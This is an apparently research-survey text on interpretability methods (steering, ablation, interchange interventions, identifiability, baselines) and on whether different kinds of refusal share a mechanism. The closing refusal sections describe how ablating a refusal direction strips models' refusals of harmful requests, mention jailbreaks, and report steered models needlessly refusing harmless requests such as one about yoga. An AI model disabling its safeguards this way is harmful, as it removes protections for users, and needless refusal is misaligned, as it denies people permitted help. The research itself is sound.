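On this evidence I would group A with B and provisionally split off C. The split is provisional because the ablation result is a single dissociation. A's direction might capture only part of a signal that all three subtypes use, with C able to manage on the rest. The next step is to fit a direction to C, confirm that it detects new examples of C, and ablate it. Three possible results would lead to different decisions:

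| A and B after ablating C's direction | C after ablating C's direction | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 12% | The dissociation is double, so keep C separate. |
| 12% | 12% | All three need C's direction, and A and B also need A's. |
| 78% | 74% | C's direction is readable but C does not depend on it, or C has a backup. The split remains provisional. |

If all three fall to 12 per cent, the right grouping depends on its purpose. One category is enough for someone who wants to switch off the whole behaviour, because a single intervention reduces all three. But someone who wants to stop A and B while keeping C needs the split, and can use A's direction.

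### Steering that spares look-alikes

For a category to pass this test, steering has to change how often its members occur and leave the frequency of its look-alikes mostly unchanged. Look-alikes of refusal might include "I can't find that file" and a story in which a character refuses an order. If steering makes these more common too, the direction may encode something broader, such as negative phrasing, or the researcher may have drawn the category too narrowly and wrongly excluded some of the look-alikes. If steering changes nothing, the researcher may have found a direction that the model doesn't use, or may have applied it at the wrong layer or strength.

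Researchers who study factual knowledge separately score whether an intervention changes the target property (the cause score) and whether it leaves other properties alone (the isolation score). Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, used both scores to look for the part of a Llama model's activations that encodes the language spoken in a city. Replacing that part of the activations for San Francisco with the same part for Paris should make the model say that French is spoken in San Francisco, without changing the continent or time zone it gives for the city.

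They trained the intervention to meet both requirements at once, but on new examples it produced the predicted results only 14.3 per cent of the time. They concluded that the method had isolated language from the other properties partly by losing most of the information about language. An intervention that does very little can easily get a good isolation score, so that score is informative only alongside a good cause score.

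### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a high-level claim, such as "the model detects harm and then refuses", is true of the low-level system, which is described in terms of directions and neurons. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) gives a general definition. It requires a map that translates low-level values into high-level ones. Intervening on the low-level system and then translating the outcome must give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention on the high-level model.

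Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y and then adds z. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a location L in the network that might hold S.
2. Patch the activations at L from a source input, say (4, 5, 6), into a run on a base input, say (1, 2, 3).
3. Make the same swap in the high-level model. S becomes 4 + 5 = 9, z is still 3, and the predicted output is 12.
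4. Compare the network's output with the prediction.

This swap is an interchange intervention. If the network did not use L in the calculation, it would still output 6. If L held the sum of all three numbers, the output would be 15.

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, even for this pair. If L held y + z, the network would add 5 + 6 to the base input's 1 and also get 12. A better source is (4, 5, 9), which would still give 12 if L held x + y but would give 15 if L held y + z. Researchers need to test many pairs, including some for which competing hypotheses predict different outputs.

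The usual summary is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. Write M(b; L ← s) for the network's output on base b after receiving the activations at L from source s, and H(b; S ← s) for the high-level model's output after the matching swap. For N pairs,

IIA = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[M(bᵢ; L ← sᵢ) = H(bᵢ; S ← sᵢ)]

The bracketed term is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise. If 83 of 100 swaps give the predicted output, the IIA is 0.83.

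Some matches provide no evidence. If the source is (2, 1, 6), S is 3 in both inputs, so the prediction is still 6, which the network would output even if L were irrelevant. Geiger and colleagues call a pair impactful when the swap changes the high-level model's output, and they focus on those pairs. A high IIA is poor evidence if it comes mostly from swaps that should change nothing.

A variable may also be spread over many neurons, in which case replacing a few whole neurons will not isolate it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the definition to distributed interchange interventions, which cover such cases. In the simplest version, the researcher swaps only the part of the activation that lies along one direction a of unit length:

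b′ = b + (s·a − b·a)a

With a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (2, 1) and s = (1, 3), the scores along a are 2 for the base and 3 for the source. The new activation is (2, 1) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 1.8), which has the source's score of 3 and differs from the base only along a. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a by freezing the model's weights and training a until swaps give the predicted outputs. A search this flexible can sometimes succeed for the wrong reasons, so it needs controls.

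### Swapping between subtypes

An interchange intervention can test a category directly if the source comes from one subtype and the base from another. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, did this for a category from linguistics. In "I know who the man liked", "who" stands for the person liked, so the sentence can end at "liked", whereas "I know that the man liked" needs another word, such as "him". Linguists call the first pattern a filler-gap construction. It occurs in many types of sentence, including "It was the boy that the man liked".

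They studied seven of these constructions in the Pythia family of language models. In the main experiment, they trained a DAS direction on six constructions and tested it on the seventh. A successful swap made the model treat a sentence without a gap as if it had one, which made the full stop after "liked" more likely. They also tested the directions on two controls, subject-verb agreement and ordinary sentences with transitive or intransitive verbs. In single-clause sentences, the directions transferred significantly better to the held-out constructions than to either control at every position tested.

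This is good evidence for a shared mechanism, but the sharing was uneven. Directions from common constructions tended to work in other constructions, and rarer constructions tended to respond to directions from others. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that a model gets too few examples of a rare construction to develop a separate mechanism, so it relies on one it learned from similar, more common sentences. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a later study of how models learn these constructions, also treats the result as a shared representation with unequal contributions.

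Testing whether different refusals share a mechanism requires swapping activations between them in both directions. Activations from weapons refusals might work in medical refusals but not the reverse, so a researcher who tried only one direction would either overstate how much the two share or miss that they share anything.

Two other results show that a category can have internal divisions that aren't part of its definition. Transfer was weaker when one sentence was about a person and the other about a thing, even within a single construction. Directions from single-clause sentences worked poorly at several positions in two-clause sentences.

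### Predicting unseen cases

A mechanism found in familiar cases should help predict what happens in unfamiliar ones. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by predicting whether a model would answer correctly. One of the five tasks was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is Mary. Earlier work had found that models solve this partly by computing a position variable, which records whether the answer is the first or second name.

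For each new prompt, they took the activations that should hold the position variable and swapped them into runs on familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the outputs changed as the high-level account predicted, the model was probably using its normal mechanism on the new prompt, so they predicted that it would answer correctly. They compared this method with the model's confidence in its answer and with an ordinary probe trained on the last token of the prompt.

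On familiar prompts, all three methods predicted which answers would be correct, with AUROCs of 0.999 for the swaps, 0.94 for confidence and 0.82 for the probe. Huang and colleagues then changed the language of the names, which reduced the model's accuracy from 98 to 83 per cent. The AUROC for the swaps was still 0.997, while confidence fell to 0.77 and the probe to 0.61. The swaps gave the best predictions for eight of ten such changes across the five tasks.

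The method had less of an advantage on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from abstract algebra to international law. On unaltered questions it scored 0.785, slightly below the model's confidence at 0.81. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because the questions share little except their format, so the known mechanism covers only a small part of what the model does to answer them. A behavioural category united mainly by its wording would probably give similar results.

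### Finding the inputs that an account fits

All the tests so far require the researcher to name the subtypes in advance. An account with an IIA of 0.6 might be slightly wrong everywhere, or right for some inputs and wrong for others, and the dividing line may not match any subtype that the researcher thought of. Geiger and colleagues looked for the largest set of inputs on which an account held. Li and colleagues developed this idea into a procedure for dividing up the inputs:

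1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly, so that ordinary mistakes do not look like failures of the account.
2. Find a location that might hold the high-level variable, using DAS or a similar method.
3. Try swaps between all pairs of inputs. Link two inputs if the swap gives the predicted result in both directions, then search for a large group in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs are linked. Set that group aside as a "bucket" and repeat if necessary.
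4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to. If it succeeds, the division is probably not an accident of the sample.

They first tried it on a model trained to compute whether "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃" is true. One location seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. The procedure divided the inputs by whether "o₁ and o₂" was true, which suggests that the location held only o₃. When "o₁ and o₂" is false, the final answer is the same as o₃, so the swaps work. When "o₁ and o₂" is true in both inputs, the answer is true whatever o₃ is, so the swaps work trivially.

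We can check this explanation against the score. If the three conditions are independent and each is true half the time, a location holding only o₃ fails when o₃ is false in the source (probability 1/2) and the two inputs differ on "o₁ and o₂" (probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8). Multiplying these probabilities gives a failure rate of 3/16 and an IIA of 0.81, close to the observed figure.

A second experiment used a task that looks like one behaviour from outside. The prompt listed ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asked who filled the cup. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct answered over 98 per cent of these questions correctly. The experiment tested the account that the model finds the position of the right statement and uses it to retrieve the name. Only 24 per cent of input pairs were linked. The bucket where the account worked contained mainly questions about the first three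 statements and the last one. Most questions about the six in between fell outside it.

A classifier using sparse autoencoder latents could pick out new inputs for which the account had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 98 per cent. The boundary between inputs that fit the account and inputs that don't was therefore a regular feature of the model, though the model's answers would not have revealed it. For the statements in the middle, the result shows that this account fails but doesn't identify the mechanism the model uses instead.

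As with any other use of IIA, testing a bucket requires a check for impactful pairs, which are pairs where the intervention should change the model's output. In the experiment on city languages, the procedure found one bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98 per cent. Swapping one English-speaking city's language for another's should change nothing, so an intervention with no effect would also pass. The buckets show which cities the method merged, but they are weak evidence that it found how the model encodes language.

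A final invented example shows how an average can hide a boundary. An account of some behaviour has an overall IIA of 0.60. The inputs turn out to form two equal groups, with an IIA of 0.95 for swaps within either group and 0.25 for swaps between them. If the researcher draws the source and base at random, half the pairs come from within a group and half from across the two:

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.475 + 0.125 = 0.60

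The account is nearly right within each group, but the values it refers to do not carry over from one group to the other, so the figure of 0.60 does not describe any actual pair of groups. If most swaps within groups have an effect, the researcher should split the category for any work that involves editing activations, since an edit designed on one group will probably fail on the other. A coarser category could still be justified, because both groups may follow the same steps but encode them differently.

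The average is more misleading when the groups differ in size. If one group contains 90 per cent of the inputs and the other 10 per cent, 82 per cent of random pairs come from the same group (0.9² + 0.1²). The overall IIA is 0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.82, which many researchers would accept as support for a single category.

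## How the tests can mislead

In a steering experiment, the choice of layer, strength and scoring method can alone produce a striking result. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) audited such experiments in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. For a concept such as Paris, they steered with the difference-in-means direction between sentences about Paris and neutral sentences, then measured how much more likely words related to Paris became.

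Whether larger models seem easier to steer can depend on the test's settings. Under a common set of defaults, the steering effect rose steadily with size across five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. These defaults used one layer and one multiplier throughout, and scored only the first token of the target word. But the length of the raw direction varied between 12 and 27 per cent of the length of the activation, with no clear relation to model size, so the same multiplier steered some models more strongly than others. The trend was no longer statistically significant when Wu and colleagues corrected any one of the units of strength, the scoring, or the fixed choice of layer and strength (the operating point).

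Their audit follows four rules:

1. Choose layers, strengths and neurons on one part of the data and measure the effect on another.
2. Express the strength as a fraction c of the activation's own length, so that h′ = h + c|h|d, where d is the direction rescaled to unit length.
3. Check that the effect is specific. The Paris direction must favour Paris words over Tokyo words, the Tokyo direction must do the opposite, and random directions must do neither.
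4. Compare each score with scores from shuffled labels or made-up concepts, and give a confidence interval.

Under these rules, the share of the 24 concepts that passed was 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75, from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest. With a hand-picked layer and strength, the shares were 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, which could easily mislead a reader into thinking that larger models are harder to steer.

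The held-out effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73. The interval includes both zero and a fairly steep rise. Wu and colleagues estimate that excluding a slope of 0.3 would require three to four times as many concepts or models. The audit therefore discredits the original evidence for a trend but does not show that there is no trend.

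Selection also inflated the results for single neurons. In one representative model, the neurons most selective for a concept had a d′ of about 6, meaning that their average activations with and without the concept were about six standard deviations apart. On new data their d′ was about 2, and for several concepts it was lower than the d′ for made-up concepts. Anyone who searches thousands of neurons for the best one is partly selecting for luck. The same is true of a researcher who tries every layer and reports the one where weapons refusals and medical refusals look most alike.

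Even a double dissociation can depend on how the researcher picks the neurons to ablate. Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's predictions in Chinese and in English. Ablating the top Chinese neurons damaged Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but ablating the top English neurons clearly damaged English more than Chinese in only five. When they ranked neurons by how strongly they activated instead, each result held in seven of the nine models tested.

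### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even careful measurements can fit more than one explanation, which is known as the problem of identifiability. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking separately for the first without the second and the second without the first.

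The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found 85 perfect circuits, each of which allowed, on average, about 536 consistent ways to assign logic gates to its neurons. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that could hold the intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, including some for each algorithm.

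The ambiguity increased with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, which is some reason to hope that models with many tasks are less ambiguous. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones. They did not search a language model, where it would be impossible to enumerate all the circuits.

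*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates the problem with a network that has two internal nodes. The input X is 0 or 1, nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Removing just one of the nodes leaves the output correct, so a test that checks only whether a circuit works alone will accept A, B, or both together. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair but leaves a tie between A and B.

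A researcher can settle this by setting each node separately. When X is 0, setting A to 1 makes the output 1, so the account containing only B is wrong. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out the account containing only A. The remaining account, which contains both nodes, is correct.

Suppose that every refusal in some model runs through two such nodes, A and B. One team studies weapons refusals and reports A, and another studies medical refusals and reports B. Comparing their reports would suggest splitting the category, even though all its members have the same mechanism. Researchers could also wrongly group subtypes that have different mechanisms, because if each subtype has thousands of acceptable circuits, there are many chances to find a match between them. It is safer to test the circuit found for one subtype directly on the other, and to report all the explanations that fit.

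Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it supports prediction and control. That seems right if the claim is only that a category is predictive. A claim that the category is causally unified, meaning that the same mechanism produces all its members, is harder to defend this way.

### Maps that can fit anything

Distributed alignment search, described in the previous section, looks for a high-level variable along straight directions in activation space. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the directions to be straight, and some properties seem to lie along curves. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the map between activations and variables can be any reversible function.

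Under fairly mild conditions, a sufficiently flexible map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can provably align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves the task. One condition is that the activations preserve all the information in the input. The map can then recover the input, compute what the algorithm would output, and set an activation that makes the network produce that output. The network appears to implement the algorithm when, in effect, the map is carrying it out.

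The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a model had to complete sentences about two people by giving the right name. In randomly initialised Pythia models, which have learned nothing, the flexible maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. The maps failed when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that were not in the maps' training data.

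Linear maps followed the models' real ability more closely, but they also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. A flexible map trained to swap activations between weapons refusals and medical refusals might therefore succeed whatever mechanisms produce them. This objection applies less to the study of filler-gap sentences by Boguraev and colleagues, which used linear directions and tested them on a construction left out of training.

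### Choosing what to compare with

The dead salmon in the title comes from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put the fish in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted the photographs' emotional content. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

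*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a similar check for language models. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained model to get a score T, such as a probe's accuracy, and then repeats it on B copies of the model with randomised weights:

p = (1 + number of random copies scoring at least T) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies do as well as the trained model, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough for a p-value just below 0.05, but only if none of them does as well as the trained model.

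Probes on BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews at every layer much better than guessing, but in this test their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable at any layer from that of probes on random copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. Much of the information was already in the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and was still there after passing through layers that had learned nothing.

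A probe's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline that fits the claim. Wu and colleagues found that probes could recover the latitude and longitude of cities from all 17 of their models, explaining 43 to 68 per cent of the variance. With shuffled labels the figure was near zero, and they called this the one finding that held everywhere. But in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports about 45 per cent from the embeddings alone, and about 38 per cent after a pass through random layers. The trained layers improved on the random ones, so the model adds something. Shuffling the labels could not have shown how little it adds, because shuffling also breaks the link between the embeddings and the coordinates.

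A similar problem affects claims that structure is stable across models. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.698 between models from different families, compared with 0.025 when the words are shuffled. But models that predict similar next words will share a good deal of structure for that reason alone, so a stricter comparison leaves much less of the overlap to explain.

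Steering experiments usually compare a direction's effect with that of a random direction of the same length, which is a weak test. In *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), steering along a behaviour's own direction moved the model's choices by 77.9 points on average, while a random direction moved them by 9.1. A direction for another behaviour, not aligned with the first, moved them by 36.0. If a direction from weapons refusals moved medical refusals by 30 points, the effect would look large compared with 9.1 but unremarkable compared with 36.0.

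Random directions can also change a model's behaviour. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) describes one that lowered the rate of social events in a model's planned stories by 6.6 and 7.8 points at two high strengths. The effect of a single random direction is therefore a poor estimate of what random directions do in general.

### Directions that detect a behaviour and suppress it

A direction that reliably detects a behaviour can also reduce that behaviour when added. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports such directions in the outputs of single attention heads, in a study of three models and five concepts, including refusal, truthfulness and wealth-seeking. In one head of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the direction for wealth-seeking separated wealth-seeking text from other text with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it made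 the model steadily less likely to choose the wealth-seeking answer.

A search for the strongest examples, three for each combination of model and concept, found inverted directions for all 15 combinations. The result shows that such directions are easy to find, but not that they are typical.

Ordinary and inverted directions both make the concept look more present in the head where the researcher adds them. In later heads that detect the same concept, an ordinary direction raises the score and an inverted one lowers it. Torop and colleagues used this difference to guess which directions were inverted without generating any text, and were right 81 per cent of the time. They then took a standard method that steers many heads at once and reversed the sign of the directions they judged to be inverted. This improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9 and 138 per cent. They regard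 the pattern in later heads as a symptom of inversion, so the cause remains unexplained.

A steering test can seem to fail because the direction has the opposite effect from the one expected. Suppose a direction detects both weapons refusals and medical refusals, but adding it makes medical refusals rarer. The direction still has a strong influence on medical refusals, so this result doesn't show that the two kinds of refusal have nothing in common. The next step is to check whether adding the direction also makes weapons refusals rarer. The researcher should choose the sign on one part of the data and test it on another, because choosing and testing it on the same data makes a chance result more likely.

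### Testing an arbitrary category

Each of these checks tests one direction or one account, so none of them shows how often a made-up category would pass the whole procedure.

A category that pools unrelated behaviours could still pass tests of detection and steering. Suppose neutral texts have an average activation of (0, 0), refusals (4, 0) and replies in French (0, 4). A category made of equal numbers of refusals and French replies has an average of (2, 2), which is also the difference-in-means direction. Refusals and French replies both score 8 along this direction and neutral texts score 0, so it detects the category perfectly. Adding it to a neutral activation moves the first coordinate halfway to the refusal average and the second halfway to the French average, which might well make both behaviours more common. A transfer test would reveal the mistake, because French replies score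 0 along a direction fitted only to refusals, the same as neutral texts.

Real steering directions can also be mixtures. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a direction for unsafe replies and found components related to rejecting requests. Removing those components changed the model's behaviour selectively.

Disagreement among the examples is one sign that a category is a mixture. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the cosine similarity between each pair's difference in activations and the average difference, and finds that steering works more reliably when this similarity is higher. In the example above, each behaviour's difference has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the pooled direction. For k equally common, unrelated behaviours of equal strength, it would be 1/√k, or 0.5 for four behaviours.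 Noise also lowers the similarity, so a low value does not prove that the category is mixed.

A more direct control is to run the entire procedure on arbitrary groupings of behaviours and count how many look unified. The idea goes back to Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, who introduced the random-label control tasks described in the first section. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict either parts of speech or random tags, and called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

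| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the MLP can learn almost any labelling, so its success is much weaker evidence.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make the task unnatural. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. Later controls often target one specific alternative explanation. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether a probe detects only an activation's position in a chain of reasoning. It shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All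 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

For a behavioural category, the control could work like this:

1. Collect a pool of narrow behaviours, say 40. It might include refusing weapons requests, refusing medical questions, praising poems, apologising for missing files and answering in French.
2. Choose the category to test, such as four kinds of refusal, and draw 200 random groups of four from the pool.
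3. Run the same procedure on every group. Fit a direction to some members, test it on the others, and then ablate it and steer with it.
4. Count the random groups that do at least as well as the real category, and calculate p as for randomised networks.

Suppose the refusals get an average transfer AUROC of 0.90. If 30 of the 200 random groups reach that score, p = 31/201, or 0.15, and the transfer result is poor evidence for the category. If only 2 reach it, p = 3/201, or 0.015.

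The procedure must search for the best layer and strength separately for every group, because an arbitrary group tested with settings chosen for refusals would be at an unfair disadvantage. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), random directions given the same search as the real ones scored within 0.19 to 1.29 points of them on one language-understanding test.

Random groups may also be too weak a comparison. Four behaviours drawn at random share very little, so four kinds of refusal could pass more often just because they probably share an apologetic tone. Adding groups with only a superficial similarity would help, such as four behaviours that all involve chemistry or all begin with an apology. If those groups pass as often as refusals do, the tests are probably detecting topic or phrasing.

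Nobody seems to have published this control for refusal, sycophancy or any other behavioural category. The closest example is probably *The Granularity Axis* (2026), which studies 75 social roles arranged in five levels from small-scale to large-scale. It recalculates the contrast between the ends of the scale 20,000 times from shuffled or randomly chosen roles. The evidence that the model orders the roles by scale was strong when the original direction stayed fixed, but weaker when each random grouping produced its own direction. The two highest levels were not significantly separated.

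*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) divides eight experimental conditions into two classes in different ways and calculates a separate baseline for each division. To test whether a classifier transfers between conditions, it scrambles the coordinates of the activations separately within each condition. This preserves the spread of values but destroys any direction the conditions share.

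Han and colleagues' ablations across 46 tasks include a partial control of this kind, since they impaired tasks in other domains far less than tasks in the same domain. But those domains came from neuroscience, and regrouping the same tasks at random would show whether other groupings separate the damage equally well.

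## Refusal: a shared core with different grounds

A chat model may decline one request because it is harmful, another because the model cannot hear the attached recording, and a third because it asks about a book that does not exist. All three replies can begin with "I'm sorry". Even as a behavioural category, refusal has unclear boundaries. For *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, three people labelled a model's replies to 450 prompts and disagreed about roughly 11 per cent of them. In one disputed case, the user asked where to take a friend for dinner and the model asked what food the friend liked.

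### One direction, then many

Research on the mechanism began with refusals of harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions by subtracting the mean activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones, then kept the direction that best controlled refusal on validation prompts. Ablating it sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. One model refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Ablation barely changed scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning, so it had not simply damaged the models.

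This is good evidence that one direction can control refusals of harmful requests, but weaker evidence about refusal in general, because the control prompts were all harmless. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead, and the reply about yoga fits that reading.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They looked for any direction that made refusal more likely when added and less likely when ablated, without changing replies to harmless requests. They then looked for whole regions of such directions, called cones. A two-dimensional cone contains every direction

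r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂, with λ₁ and λ₂ at least zero and not both zero

where b₁ and b₂ are at right angles. If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone contains (3, 4) but not (3, −4). They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although more of the directions had weak effects as the number of dimensions rose.

Orthogonal directions can still affect each other because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one refusal direction, the activations in later layers also aligned less with a second, orthogonal direction. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence, under which ablating either direction must leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions nearly met this condition, and ablating them together had more effect than ablating one.

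They concluded that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. That may be too strong, since two directions can be independent in this sense and still feed the same later component. They also optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which they list as a limitation, and they had generated those replies by intervening on the original difference-in-means direction. They studied only refusals of harmful requests, so the cone they found doesn't show whether other types of refusal share its mechanism.

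### Judging a request harmful and declining it

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped by harmfulness, so an accepted harmful request resembled other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model refused, so the same request resembled other accepted ones.

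Steering along a direction from either position made models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues could not distinguish the two directions by refusal rates alone. They added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

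The result for harmfulness is convincing, because a direction that merely promoted negative words would not have produced "Certainly". The result for refusal is less convincing. The refusal direction promotes words like "No", so the model might have kept answering "No" even if its assessment of harm had changed. A commenter on a LessWrong summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* pointed out that answering "No" to this question isn't a refusal. One of the researchers replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting the words that usually begin a refusal. It remains open whether models also represent the decision to decline separately from those words.

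Later work supports the separation but also shows that a measure of harmfulness can easily go wrong. *HARC* (2026) reports that the similarity between the two directions varies with depth, and finds this structure in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions diverge most in the late layers. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examined 75 pretraining runs and found that in 71 of them, the final token of the instruction explained the scores along the harm direction. This casts more doubt on Zhao and colleagues' grouping of activations than on their steering result, because a direction that encoded only how a prompt ends would probably not change the model's answer to a question about harm.

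Mistaken refusals, in which a model refuses a harmless request, give another reason to distinguish the two. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues) computed one direction from refused harmful requests and another from refused harmless ones, comparing each set with harmless requests that the model answered. If both directions mainly encoded refusal, they should have been similar, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. The direction for mistaken refusals was somewhat less stable across samples, but not by enough to explain the low similarity. A direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts therefore seems to encode a good deal about harm and perhaps little that is common to all refusals.

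### Eleven sets of refusals

Joad and colleagues then asked whether the single-direction account holds when the reason for refusing isn't safety. They built 11 sets of prompts from four benchmarks. Seven concerned safety or content policy, including hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. One of these seven came from a benchmark for needless refusals. The other four contained requests that treat the model as a person, incomplete requests, indeterminate requests, and requests for things the model can't do, such as transcribing audio. They computed a direction for each set and tested the directions in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

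In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two sets' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Directions from different samples of the same set nearly always had a similarity above 0.95, so the differences between sets were not sampling noise. The directions formed two clusters, one with the seven safety and policy sets and one with the other four.

A similarity of 0.5 might suggest that two kinds of refusal share half a mechanism, but ten of the sets used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison. Write m₁ and m₂ for the average activations of two refused sets and b for the harmless average, all measured from a common centre. If the three vectors are at right angles and have the same length, the refused sets have nothing in common, and yet

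cos(m₁ − b, m₂ − b) = |b|² / (√2|b| × √2|b|) = 0.5

Real activations won't fit these assumptions exactly, but the shared comparison pool could still account for much of the typical similarity. Differences between pairs are more informative, because those ten sets all have the same baseline. Hate speech and crime had a similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.13 for general safety refusals and incomplete requests.

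#### Why steering and ablation disagree

At the main strength, steering with any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92 per cent of harmful prompts and at least 92 per cent of harmless ones. Joad and colleagues compare this near-identical behaviour to a single control knob, but a model that refuses nearly everything leaves little room for directions to differ. The directions differed more at a lower strength, where the four non-safety directions made Gemma refuse 38 to 40 per cent of the harmless prompts and the seven safety and policy directions made it refuse 56 to 82 per cent. Their appendix describes the near-identical behaviour as a limit that the directions approach at high strength.

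The directions also changed the reasons the model gave for refusing. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the direction from requests that treat it as a person, it cited its limited abilities in all of its refusals of harmful prompts. With the direction from incomplete requests, it treated a clear request as unclear in 76 per cent of its refusals. The pattern was less consistent in the other models. In Llama, for example, the first direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

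Ablation separated the sets more clearly. Joad and colleagues removed one safety-derived direction and measured how many prompts in each set the models still refused:

| Set | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Crime | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| General safety | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Safety, from the same benchmark as the four sets below | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
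| Treating the model as a person | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Incomplete | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Indeterminate | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Unsupported | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

After the ablation, refusal rates mostly remained at about 0.3 to 0.5 in the four non-safety sets and fell close to zero in most of the others. The Gemma column is the most reliable because Joad and colleagues tested all three models on prompts that Gemma had refused before the ablation. In Gemma, over half of the non-safety refusals disappeared along with the safety refusals, and the rest did not depend on the safety direction.

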